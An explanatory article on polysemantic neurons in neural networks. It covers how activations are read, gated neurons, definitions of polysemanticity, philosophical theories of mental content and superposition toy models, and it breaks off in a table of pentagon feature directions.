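# Polysemantic neurons: does a unit that responds to unrelated inputs stand for one category?

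## Neurons, activations and mixed responses

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output using many small arithmetic elements, called neurons or units, arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers inside them, and no engineer decides what any particular neuron will do. To learn what a trained network has learned, researchers have therefore often picked one neuron and looked for the inputs that raise its value. Some neurons respond to one kind of input, such as curves at a certain angle or the heads of dogs. Others respond strongly to inputs with no evident connection, such as the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They are a long-standing problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations.

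### What a neuron computes

A neuron receives a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sum $w \cdot x$ grows as $x$ points more closely in the direction of the weights $w$, so the neuron in effect measures how much of that direction its input contains. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, the neuron is copied with the same weights at every position in the image, and "a unit" usually means the whole set of copies.

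Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each token separately. In a transformer, "neuron" means a hidden element of an MLP block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

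$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector. Because the stream is a sum, one can isolate each neuron's contribution. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the stream on each token, scaled by its activation. The text affects only this scaling, so the contribution always lies along the same line. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

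Most recent open models, including the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, use a more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe it by three weight vectors: a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. In the common variant, SwiGLU, the activation is a product of two terms:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

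Swish behaves much like ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative $z$, to a minimum of about −0.28. The input term has no minimum, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If the gate term is 3 and the input term is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. If the input term is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts that multiple instead. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles. The choice of which pole to call positive is a convention because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both the input and output vectors does not change what the neuron does.

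Positive and negative activations can each arise in two ways. For example, a gate term of −1 and an input term of −2 also give a positive activation, though only about 0.5.

A neuron that responds to one subject at its positive pole and another at its negative pole will look mixed to a researcher who ignores the sign, but each pole may look clean when examined separately. Studying only the positive pole leaves out half of the neuron's behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a current model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, exert most of their influence on later layers at both extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd.

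### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The method that takes the least effort is to run the network over a large dataset and keep the inputs on which the neuron's activation was highest. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, does this with about 20 million tokens of text and stores the 16 most extreme examples for each quantity it records. The examples are real inputs, and a person can read them in a minute.

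The images that activate a neuron most strongly can still mislead. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. If it activates a neuron, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the grass contributed. A short list of top images also leaves out those ranked just below. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit whose top nine images were all human faces, but which also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion.

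The problem is worse for gated neurons. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that closely matches the direction that makes "again" the next word. Yet when its gate and input terms are both positive, its strongest activations fall on tokens such as "door" and the end of "volcanoes", and Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in them. They did find a pattern when both terms were negative, which happened on about 17% of tokens. The largest activations in those cases came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, for example after "once". These activations are positive but too weak to appear in a list of the neuron's strongest activations, so a researcher who saw only that list would probably have dismissed the neuron as meaningless.

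A second approach builds the input from scratch. Starting from random noise, an algorithm works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, takes a step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, state the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( a(x) - R(x) \right)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The attraction of the method is that it separates causes from companions. If the algorithm draws grass around the lawn mower, then grass probably raises the activation. But a good deal depends on $R$. With no penalty the result tends to be a "fooling" image, a field of noise that excites the neuron and resembles nothing. With a strong penalty learned from real photographs the images become realistic, and it gets hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the penalty.

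Synthesis also tends to produce a single extreme image, even when many different images would activate the neuron. To find more of them, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activated a neuron, sorted them into clusters, and started a separate synthesis from the average of each cluster. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and others, instead generates several images at once and penalises similarity between them. One unit in the article seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, but the more varied images suggested that it responded to fur texture. The dataset images that activated it supported this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, penalising similarity can introduce details, such as stray eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

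Text does not allow this pixel-by-pixel adjustment, because a token cannot be altered slightly. A rough counterpart is to write passages intended to activate a particular neuron. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions of what individual neurons respond to, and produced text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The remaining method is to sample inputs from the whole range of activations. Some tools do this by quantile, showing examples from the top 0.1% and others from, say, the bottom half. The same unit can look mixed or clean depending on which part of the range is sampled. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) measured this for a feature, meaning a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent one concept. The feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the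 training text. Arabic accounted for 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. This was a feature rather than a neuron, but the same point applies to neurons.

A modest random sample will seldom include a rare kind of input, even one that activates the neuron strongly. Sampling can also exaggerate how much a neuron's mixed responses matter. Weak activations add little of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, so mixed responses at that level may hardly affect what the model does. Bricken and colleagues therefore suggest weighting each example by its activation.

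### Two mixed neurons

The best-known mixed neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Feature Visualization* reports that a varied set of images synthesised for this neuron showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) list its responses in more detail: the eyes and whiskers of a cat's face, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They argue that the neuron is responding to both cats and cars, "not some subtle shared feature", because a shared property should have appeared in the synthesised images, which instead showed recognisable pieces of each. This is decent evidence, though it relies on the researchers being able to recognise a shared property when they see one. Tigges and colleagues caution that responses which look unrelated may turn out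 to have a regularity once the computation is better understood.

The example from language comes from a much smaller system, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues trained. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the lines a browser sends to a server to request a page) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a description that covers all four but excludes most other writing, especially since Korean uses a different alphabet from the rest.

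Both networks use ReLU, so neither neuron's activation can be negative. The mixture therefore can't be two clean responses with opposite signs. All four kinds of text raise the language neuron's activation, and the neuron adds the same output vector each time.

Mixed neurons make a computation hard to trace. Olah and colleagues explain that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which no one can examine separately.

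The idea that a network may spread one concept over many units, and use one unit for many concepts, goes back at least to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in the 1980s. In 2016 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune argued that existing methods wrongly assumed each neuron responds to only one kind of input. In most of their examples, the inputs looked different but were related. The unit for "grocery store", for instance, responded both to rows of produce and to the shopfront seen from the car park. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, trace what were perhaps the first explicit reports of neurons with unrelated meanings to 2016 supplementary material from Nguyen's group and to *Feature Visualization* in 2017. *Feature Visualization* also suggested that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. In 2020 *Zoom In* included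 a glossary entry for "polysemantic" and proposed a cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

### What "polysemantic" means

Here, a concept is a property of inputs that one can state without mentioning the network, such as "contains a cat face". A monosemantic neuron responds strongly to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several that seem unrelated. This is close to the older usage in the glossary of *Zoom In*, which defines a polysemantic feature as one that responds to multiple unrelated variables behind the input and contrasts it with a "pure" feature, which responds to one. These definitions concern only what makes the neuron fire.

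Barez and colleagues ask for more. On their definition a neuron $n$ is polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and token positions $t_1$ and $t_2$ at which the concepts occur, such that

- the activations $n^{t_1}(x_1)$ and $n^{t_2}(x_2)$ are both large, and
- interventions on these activations causally influence behaviour associated with both concepts.

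An intervention might be an ablation, switching the neuron off or fixing it at a neutral value to see what changes. The second condition is new and can change the conclusion. Suppose someone ablated the four-topic language neuron and found that the model got worse at predicting Korean and citations but no worse at dialogue or HTTP requests. Under the older definitions the neuron has four meanings, but under the review's definition it is polysemantic because of only the first two, and its response to the others is a by-product. None of the reading methods described above could establish this, because they all examine the neuron's inputs rather than the effects of its output.

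The review's definition is looser in another respect, because it requires the two concepts to be distinct but drops the older requirement that they be unrelated. Read literally, it would cover a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, if these count as two concepts. *Zoom In* calls that neuron "multifaceted", a wider class that includes any unit responding to several different cases, and reserves "polysemantic" for units that respond to unrelated cases. The word "large" also needs care, because a gated neuron might have a strongly positive activation for one concept and a strongly negative one for another. These push the stream in opposite directions, so it makes sense to judge positive and negative activations separately.

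Any definition of this kind still requires deciding where one concept ends and the next begins. Another neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model responds to a mixture of languages other than English. It is polysemantic if Russian and Korean count as two concepts, but not if "text that is not in English" counts as one. Asking whether the property can be put into words doesn't help, because even an unrelated pair can be described that way, as in "contains a cat face or the front of a car".

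A class of inputs counts as a category here if there is a reason to group them beyond the fact that one unit responds to them all. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts might stand for one category, if there is such a reason for the network to treat them alike. It might instead stand for several categories at once, with the activations of other neurons indicating which is present. Or it might stand for no category, because its activation is only part of patterns that make sense across many neurons together.

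## What it takes for a unit to stand for one category

There is a sense in which every neuron stands for one category. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and collect all the inputs on which the neuron's activation exceeds it:

$$S_\theta = \{x : a(x) > \theta\}$$

The inputs that activate a neuron above a given threshold form a single set, even if the neuron has random weights and sits in an untrained network. The set grows as the threshold falls, and nothing in the neuron's arithmetic makes one threshold the right one. If standing for one category only means having such a set, then learning that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 stands for one category gives no information about the network.

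Something else therefore has to unite the set of inputs. It might be a property they share, a common effect on the rest of the network, or a common reason why training produced the neuron's weights.

### Four tests

The four tests for whether a unit stands for one category are response, shared property, use and selection. Every neuron passes the response test, including the one that responds to both cats and cars.

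The shared-property test requires a property that can be stated without mentioning the neuron and that predicts which new inputs will activate it. "Contains a cat face or the front of a car" seems to qualify, since it would correctly predict the response to a new photograph of a cat. To exclude such lists, the test must also require that a property found in one group of inputs predict the response to the other. Suppose a researcher studies only the cat photographs and works out what in them raises the activation. If it is two shiny round spots on either side of a central shape, that property should also predict the response to car fronts, with their headlights and grilles, and perhaps to owls and swimming goggles. If it is whiskers and fur, it doesn't predict the response to cars.

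The neuron probably fails this test, judging by the synthesised images. But Barez and colleagues count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, even if people have no word for it. The cats and cars could share a property of this kind that a person looking at the pictures would miss.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines two input features that are independent random variables and do not interact in the process that generates the data. This criterion works well for artificial data, where the researcher wrote the process, but is harder to apply to photographs. Most ImageNet pictures have one main subject, so the presence of a cat makes a car less likely. The two are therefore not strictly independent, though hardly anyone would call them related for that reason. Independence is good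 evidence that two concepts are unrelated, but it is not a requirement.

The use test concerns the neuron's output: does the rest of the network respond in the same way to every firing? In one sense it must, since later layers receive only a number, and the number 4 is the same whether a cat or a car produced it. But the effect of that number can depend on other neurons. Suppose that one later unit detects cars and another detects cats. Both read the mixed neuron's activation $a$. The car unit also reads a wheel neuron, $w$, and the cat unit a fur neuron, $f$:

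$$\text{car} = \text{ReLU}(a + w - 1), \qquad \text{cat} = \text{ReLU}(a + f - 1)$$

In a photograph of a car, $a = 1$, $w = 1$ and $f = 0$, so the car unit gives 1 and the cat unit gives 0. In a photograph of a cat, $a = 1$, $w = 0$ and $f = 1$, so the car unit gives 0 and the cat unit gives 1. If someone switches the mixed neuron off, both units give 0 in both photographs. The neuron fails the use test because the same activation helps to produce "car" in one picture and "cat" in the other. It would pass if later units read $a$ alone, for example to lower the score of every kind of food. Finding out which case the real neuron resembles requires evidence about how later units use its activation, because no collection of its inputs can settle the question.

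Under the selection test, what a neuron stands for depends on why training kept its weights. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors on the training examples. Suppose that responding to cats reduced errors and responding to cars did not, and that the neuron responded to cars only because car fronts slightly resemble cat faces in the output of earlier layers. Then the neuron's function is to detect cats, and its response to cars is a by-product. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability and the philosophy of mind, gives a biological parallel. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is only to pump, because only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive.

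If each response reduced errors separately, the neuron has two functions. This seems more likely for the cat-and-car neuron, because training on ImageNet's labels penalises confusing cars with cats, and so would have tended to remove the response to cars if it only increased errors. This is still a guess, because the finished weights don't show how they developed. Checking it would require copies of the network saved during training, or a new training run without the car photographs.

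### The disjunction problem

These tests can give conflicting results, so it matters which of them, if any, determines what a neuron stands for. Philosophers have spent decades on the closely related question of how a brain state can be about something in the world.

The simplest proposal, which the philosopher Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. On this theory, no one could ever mistake one thing for another, because whatever reliably caused the symbol would be part of its meaning. Suppose that seeing a horse reliably causes a certain symbol in someone's mind, and that seeing a cow on a dark night does too. We would normally say that the symbol means "horse" and that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But on the crude causal theory the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person has made no mistake. This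 is called the disjunction problem, because "disjunction" is the logician's term for a statement joined by "or".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other unwanted causes. A dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" might produce the symbol for "dog". The pattern of light on the retina is another unwanted cause, since it comes between the dog and the symbol whenever someone sees a dog. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, adds the converse problem that not all cats cause the "cat" symbol.

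Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that in machine learning, too, correlations between a network's internal states and its inputs cannot by themselves determine what the states represent, or distinguish a correct response from an error. In the dialogue on misrepresentation, an activation that stands for horses sometimes comes on by mistake for cows at night, and a researcher who looks only at correlations will take it for polysemantic. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may therefore stand for one category and sometimes respond in error.

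The philosophers treat "horse or cow on a dark night" as an obviously wrong answer that a good theory must rule out, but "cat or car" might be the right answer for the cat-and-car neuron. A theory of content helps here only if it rules out the "or" when responding to the second cause is a mistake, and can allow it when it isn't.

One early proposal was that only causes operating in normal conditions, such as good light, count towards a symbol's meaning. Fodor objected that the symbol might then just as well mean "dog in good light". The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a symbol acquires its meaning during a period of learning, so that later misfires are errors. Fodor replied that there is no principled point at which learning ends. He also pointed out that a fox seen just before the end would have caused the symbol too, so the pupil might equally have learned "dog or fox". The objection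 about when learning ends has little force for most neural networks, because their training stops at a definite step and leaves the weights fixed. The fox objection still applies, because a car that activates a neuron after training would also have activated it at the last step of training.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to rank the causes. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists his conditions, which for the symbol "horse" come to this:

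- It is a law that horses cause the symbol.
- Horses actually cause some of its occurrences.
- If anything else actually causes the symbol, it does so only because horses do, and horses do not cause it only because the other thing does. This dependence holds at a given moment, whatever the history.
- Things other than horses actually cause some of its occurrences.

Cows on dark nights cause the symbol only because they look like horses. If horses stopped causing it, cows would too, but if cows stopped, say because someone put up a street lamp, horses would still cause it. This one-way dependence makes horses the fundamental cause and cows a source of error. The clause about history excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell came to make them salivate only because food already did, but salivation does not mean "food".

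In the cat-and-car neuron, the two responses may well be independent. Suppose that the response to cats comes from weights on earlier units for eyes and whiskers, and the response to cars from weights on units for windows and bodywork. Setting the cat weights to zero would leave the response to cars intact, and vice versa. Neither "cat" nor "car" would then meet Fodor's dependence condition, because neither response depends on the other.

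The category "cat or car" also fails Fodor's conditions. If it is broadened to include every input that activates the neuron, it fails the last condition, because nothing outside the category activates the neuron. If it includes only cats and cars, it leaves out foxes, which also appeared in the images synthesised for this neuron. The foxes' effect would then have to depend on the law that cats or cars activate the neuron. But setting the car weights to zero breaks that law, and foxes would presumably still activate the neuron. Asymmetric dependence therefore does not establish what the neuron stands for. The neuron may still stand for something, because Fodor offered a sufficient condition for meaning, not a necessary one.

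The same thing happens with ordinary categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dog's appearance and its bark, which cause the symbol "dog" by separate routes. Breaking either route leaves the other working, so neither is fundamental, yet "dog" clearly stands for one category. The "grocery store" neuron described by Nguyen and colleagues is probably similar, with different weights responsible for its responses to rows of produce and to the shopfront. So a neuron is not mixed just because two of its responses are independent. The appearance and the bark belong together because both come from dogs, and cats and cars seem to lack a shared property of this kind.

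Mariano goes further and argues that independent causes are everywhere. For example, if someone remembers a tree with the word "cow" cut into its bark, trees may bring the word to mind whether or not cows do. The same objection applies to brains, where an electrode can make a neuron fire, and to networks, where a researcher can set any neuron's activation by hand without a suitable input. If this counts as a cause, any neuron set this way fails Fodor's dependence condition.

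### Content from use

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau start from what a state leads to and largely set aside what causes it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the argument in a general form, using Millikan's distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer:

- A consumer responds to a state $R$ with some behaviour $B$.
- The consumer has the biological purpose of achieving an end $E$.
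- There is a condition $C$ that ensures that $B$ achieves $E$.
- The producer therefore has the function of producing $R$ when $C$ holds, and $R$ represents $C$.

Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them avoid capture if an eagle is near and otherwise wastes their time, so on his account the call means "eagle". It would still mean "eagle", rather than "eagle, cloud or aeroplane", if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because Papineau does not define the call's meaning by what causes it.

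Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. Papineau suggests that an edge detector in the visual system represents edges because the mechanism that builds up whole objects uses its output in ways that suit edges. This is close to how one layer of a network feeds the next. Networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren point out that in Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, functions can come from learning as well as from natural selection. Shea developed this partly in response to Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a man. Shea accepts that the copy's states would have no settled content at first, but holds that they would acquire it as the copy learned from its successes and failures. A trained network has already had such feedback. If another network had the same weights by chance, it would label every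 photograph identically without ever having had that feedback. For someone who only wants to predict what a network will do, this is a reason to care more about use than about selection.

The account determines what the cat-and-car neuron represents, even if its two responses are independent. We can treat the later layers as the consumer, raising the scores of certain labels as the behaviour, and a correct label as the end. If every firing raises the scores for cats and cars together, the condition for success is that the picture contains a cat or a car, so the neuron's content is "cat or car". If instead a cat unit and a car unit each combine the neuron's output with other evidence, as in the equations above, there are two consumers with different conditions for success, and the firing represents a cat for one and a car for the other.

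The argument is weakest in its choice of consumer. If the whole later network counts as a single consumer whose purpose is to produce the right label, the content is "cat or car" again, even if the network contains separate cat and car units. Papineau discusses a similar problem with frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. The state that triggers the snap helps to catch an insect, fill the stomach and deliver nutrients, so it could be called a sign of any of these. His solution is to find the system in which the signal first appears as a component. For the frog, this is the prey-catching system, whose specific task is to catch insects. The solution works there because the prey-catching system is part of the feeding system. The cat and car circuits are different because neither contains the other, and the mixed neuron is a component of both. Papineau does allow one state to have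 two functions, as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling. But in his mental example, a flattering belief about one's own status, the second function is to boost self-esteem. That function is not representational, whereas both of the mixed neuron's functions would be.

In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) runs into much the same difficulty in neuroscience. He argues that it is naive to say neurons represent a dog just because they fire when one appears. One also has to specify how the rest of the system can decode their activity. Several decodings are usually possible, and his rule is to choose the quantity from which all the others follow. If one can decode both an object's position and the square of its position, the neurons represent position. This rule doesn't settle whether a unit that responds to both cats and cars represents "cat" or "car", since neither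 follows from the other.

If a state's content depends on how it is used, that content can also look strange to someone who has seen only the inputs. Papineau discusses Paul Pietroski's story about the kimu, imaginary creatures that evolve a sensitivity to red. It leads them up hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and their predators, the snorf, cannot easily follow them there. On Papineau's account, their state means something like "no snorf here", although only redness triggers it. He defends this for a creature in which the state has only one use, but accepts that it might well mean "red" if it guided many kinds of behaviour. Similarly, suppose the language neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean had only one effect, making the word "the" less likely. On this account, it would stand for a single category, roughly "places where 'the' is a poor guess", which few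 people would think of from reading the examples.

A commenter on the misrepresentation dialogue proposes a way to decide what an activation means without knowing its history. If the "horse" activation leads to a confident prediction that a flashlight will reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, then the activation was a mistake. If it leads to even odds of brown fur and black-and-white patches, then "horse or cow at night" accurately describes what it means. Researchers can check this in a network because they can measure how a unit's firing affects later layers without knowing how training went.

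### Three readings of a mixed neuron

A neuron that fails the shared-property test might still stand for one disjunctive category. A park notice that forbids dogs and bicycles creates such a category. Dogs and bicycles have little in common, but the keeper turns both away. Cats and cars would form a category in this sense if later layers responded to both in the same way. Their shared effect on those layers would then unite them, not merely the fact that they activate the same neuron.

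The neuron might instead be an ambiguous sign, with two contents and a context that determines which one applies. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes measuring ambiguity by the conditional entropy $H(I|R)$, the uncertainty about the interpretation $I$ that remains once one knows the representation $R$. If half of the neuron's strong activations come from cats and half from cars, its ambiguity is one bit. If the fur and wheel neurons always show which is present, the three neurons together have zero ambiguity. But the result depends on the list of interpretations. If the list has "cat or car" as a single entry, the mixed neuron has no ambiguity. Someone therefore has to choose the categories before the measure can be used to compare neurons.

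Or the neuron might be part of a larger sign and have no content of its own, just as the letters c-o-w do not mean "cow" in "cowage", the name of a tropical plant. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, suggests that the features of a language model are more plausibly patterns of many neurons firing together. If so, a single neuron does not mean "cat" or "car" on its own.

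In the equations for the cat and car units, the choice between these readings may depend on a single constant. When the constant is 1, the mixed neuron has no effect on its own, since both units give 0 when $a = 1$ and the other two are 0. One could therefore say that the mixed neuron and the wheel neuron together are the sign for a car, and that each is a fragment of it. If the constant were 0.5, the mixed neuron alone would raise both units to 0.5, which fits "cat or car". Adding the wheel neuron would then raise the car unit to 1.5 and leave the cat unit at 0.5, much as context narrows down an ambiguous word. Since one constant can make this difference, many real neurons probably fall somewhere in between.

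The word "polysemantic" does not distinguish the cases. Linguists use "polysemy" for one word with several related senses, such as the "mouth" of a person and of a river. They use "homonymy" for unrelated words that happen to have the same form, with "bank" as the standard example. A neuron that is polysemantic in the older sense would be homonymous in linguists' terms, and their "polysemy" is closer to "multifaceted". The looser definition in Barez and colleagues covers both. A neuron reported as polysemantic may therefore respond to two views of a shop or to cats and cars, and only the shop views share an obvious category.

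### Vehicles, contents and decompositions

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects passages where interpretability researchers use it for something inside the network, such as a curve detector, and others where they use it for something in the picture, such as a curve. He recommends the philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the internal thing that represents, and its content, the external thing it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

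A neuron stands for one category only if it is a vehicle and carries one content. It is not a vehicle on the fragment reading, and it is one vehicle with two contents on the ambiguous reading. A gated neuron may be two vehicles if its positive and negative poles carry different contents. A single network can contain all of these. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that we should allow for several kinds of vehicle in the same network, as there are in natural languages and apparently in the nervous system.

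In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into vehicles. Much of the field describes its goal as finding the "true" features, or as cutting networks at their joints. Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features. Depending on the experimenter's settings, the same model yields fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones. Researchers tend to see this as a defect because they assume that one of the dictionaries ought to be correct. Williams and colleagues reply that biology rarely has a single correct level of description. One can treat the firing of a brain cell as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and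 both are legitimate accounts of a mechanism. They judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which can vary with the purpose.

Whether a neuron that responds to both cats and cars stands for one category may depend in part on how the answer will be used. "Cat or car" is an adequate description for predicting when the neuron will fire, but tracing how the network arrived at the label "cat" requires separating its responses to cats from its responses to cars. Barez and colleagues raise the related worry that several explanations can fit the same observed behaviour, and that a label such as "borzoi detector" partly reflects the choices of the person who applied it.

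Some descriptions are still better than others. The standard that Williams and colleagues propose is one way of ranking them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. The equations above can be used to compare descriptions by working out what happens if someone switches the mixed neuron off while the model processes a photograph of a car. If the neuron stood for "cat or car" and raised both scores whenever it fired, both scores should fall. If it is an ambiguous sign that other neurons disambiguate, only the car score should fall. In the equations, the car unit drops from 1 to 0 and the cat unit stays at 0, so the disjunctive description is wrong, whatever the researcher's purpose. The fragment description predicts the same result as the ambiguous-sign description.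 Whether we say that the mixed neuron carries two contents, or that it carries none and the pairs do, we are describing the same arithmetic, and no experiment on these units would favour either description.

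## Superposition and the other causes of mixed responses

Which reading fits a mixed neuron depends partly on why training mixed its responses. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Polysemanticity is what researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is a proposed cause of it, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. A layer with 10,000 neurons that represented only ten features would not be in superposition, even if every neuron responded to all ten.

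### Two features on one dimension

The standard demonstration comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to pass a list of numbers through a narrower layer and then rebuild the list. Each number $x_i$ stands for one feature of an imaginary input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. It is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

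$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

where $x$ has $n$ entries and the hidden layer $h$ has only $m$. Each column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and multiplying by $W^T$ measures how much of each direction $h$ contains. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

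The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. One option is $W = [1, -1]$ with $b = 0$, which gives $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the output is (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, at 0.6, then $h = -0.6$ and the output is (0, 0.6). Both outputs are correct. But if both features are present at these values, $h = 0.2$ and the output is (0.2, 0), because the features mostly cancel, and they would cancel completely if their strengths were equal.

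The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce (0.8, −0.8), and the error on the second feature would be as large as the value of the first. This unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference. Elhage and colleagues show that, for a purely linear network, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i (1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the rise is always at least as large as the fall once there are more features than dimensions, so representing the extra features never reduces the total. With a ReLU on the output, a negative overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is active.

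Whether to share the unit therefore depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is active in 5% of inputs, independently. Exactly one is active in 9.5% of inputs ($2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95$), and both are active in 0.25%. If the features matter equally, sharing the unit gives an average loss of about 0.0008. Giving the unit to the first feature and always guessing the average value for the second gives a loss of about 0.016, roughly 19 times as much.

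Importance matters as well. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active and $r$ the importance of the second feature relative to the first, with $r$ at most 1. Working out the two losses shows that sharing is better when

$$p < \frac{4r}{2 + 5r}$$

If the two features are equally important, they should share the unit when each is active less than about 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 16%, because sharing adds only a minor feature but distorts a valuable one whenever both are active.

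As the features become rarer, the better of these two settings switches abruptly at the threshold from $W = [1, 0]$ to $W = [1, -1]$. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing. They tested this by training ten networks at each of many combinations of frequency and importance, and found the same sharp boundaries that the formulas predict.

### Five features in two dimensions

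The same experiment, with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions, produced three arrangements depending on how sparse the features were. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

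Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and the others 144° apart, so the overlaps are $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. If only feature A is active, at 1, and the directions have length 1, then multiplying by $W^T W$ gives 1 for A, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the others. The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. Slightly longer directions and a bias of −0.45 would remove those too and still recover A exactly, but a feature active at 0.5 would then come out as only 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative bias, a compromise between these two errors.

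The pentagon's coordinates give each hidden unit's responses. Suppose feature A points along the horizontal axis and the others follow in order.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal unit | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
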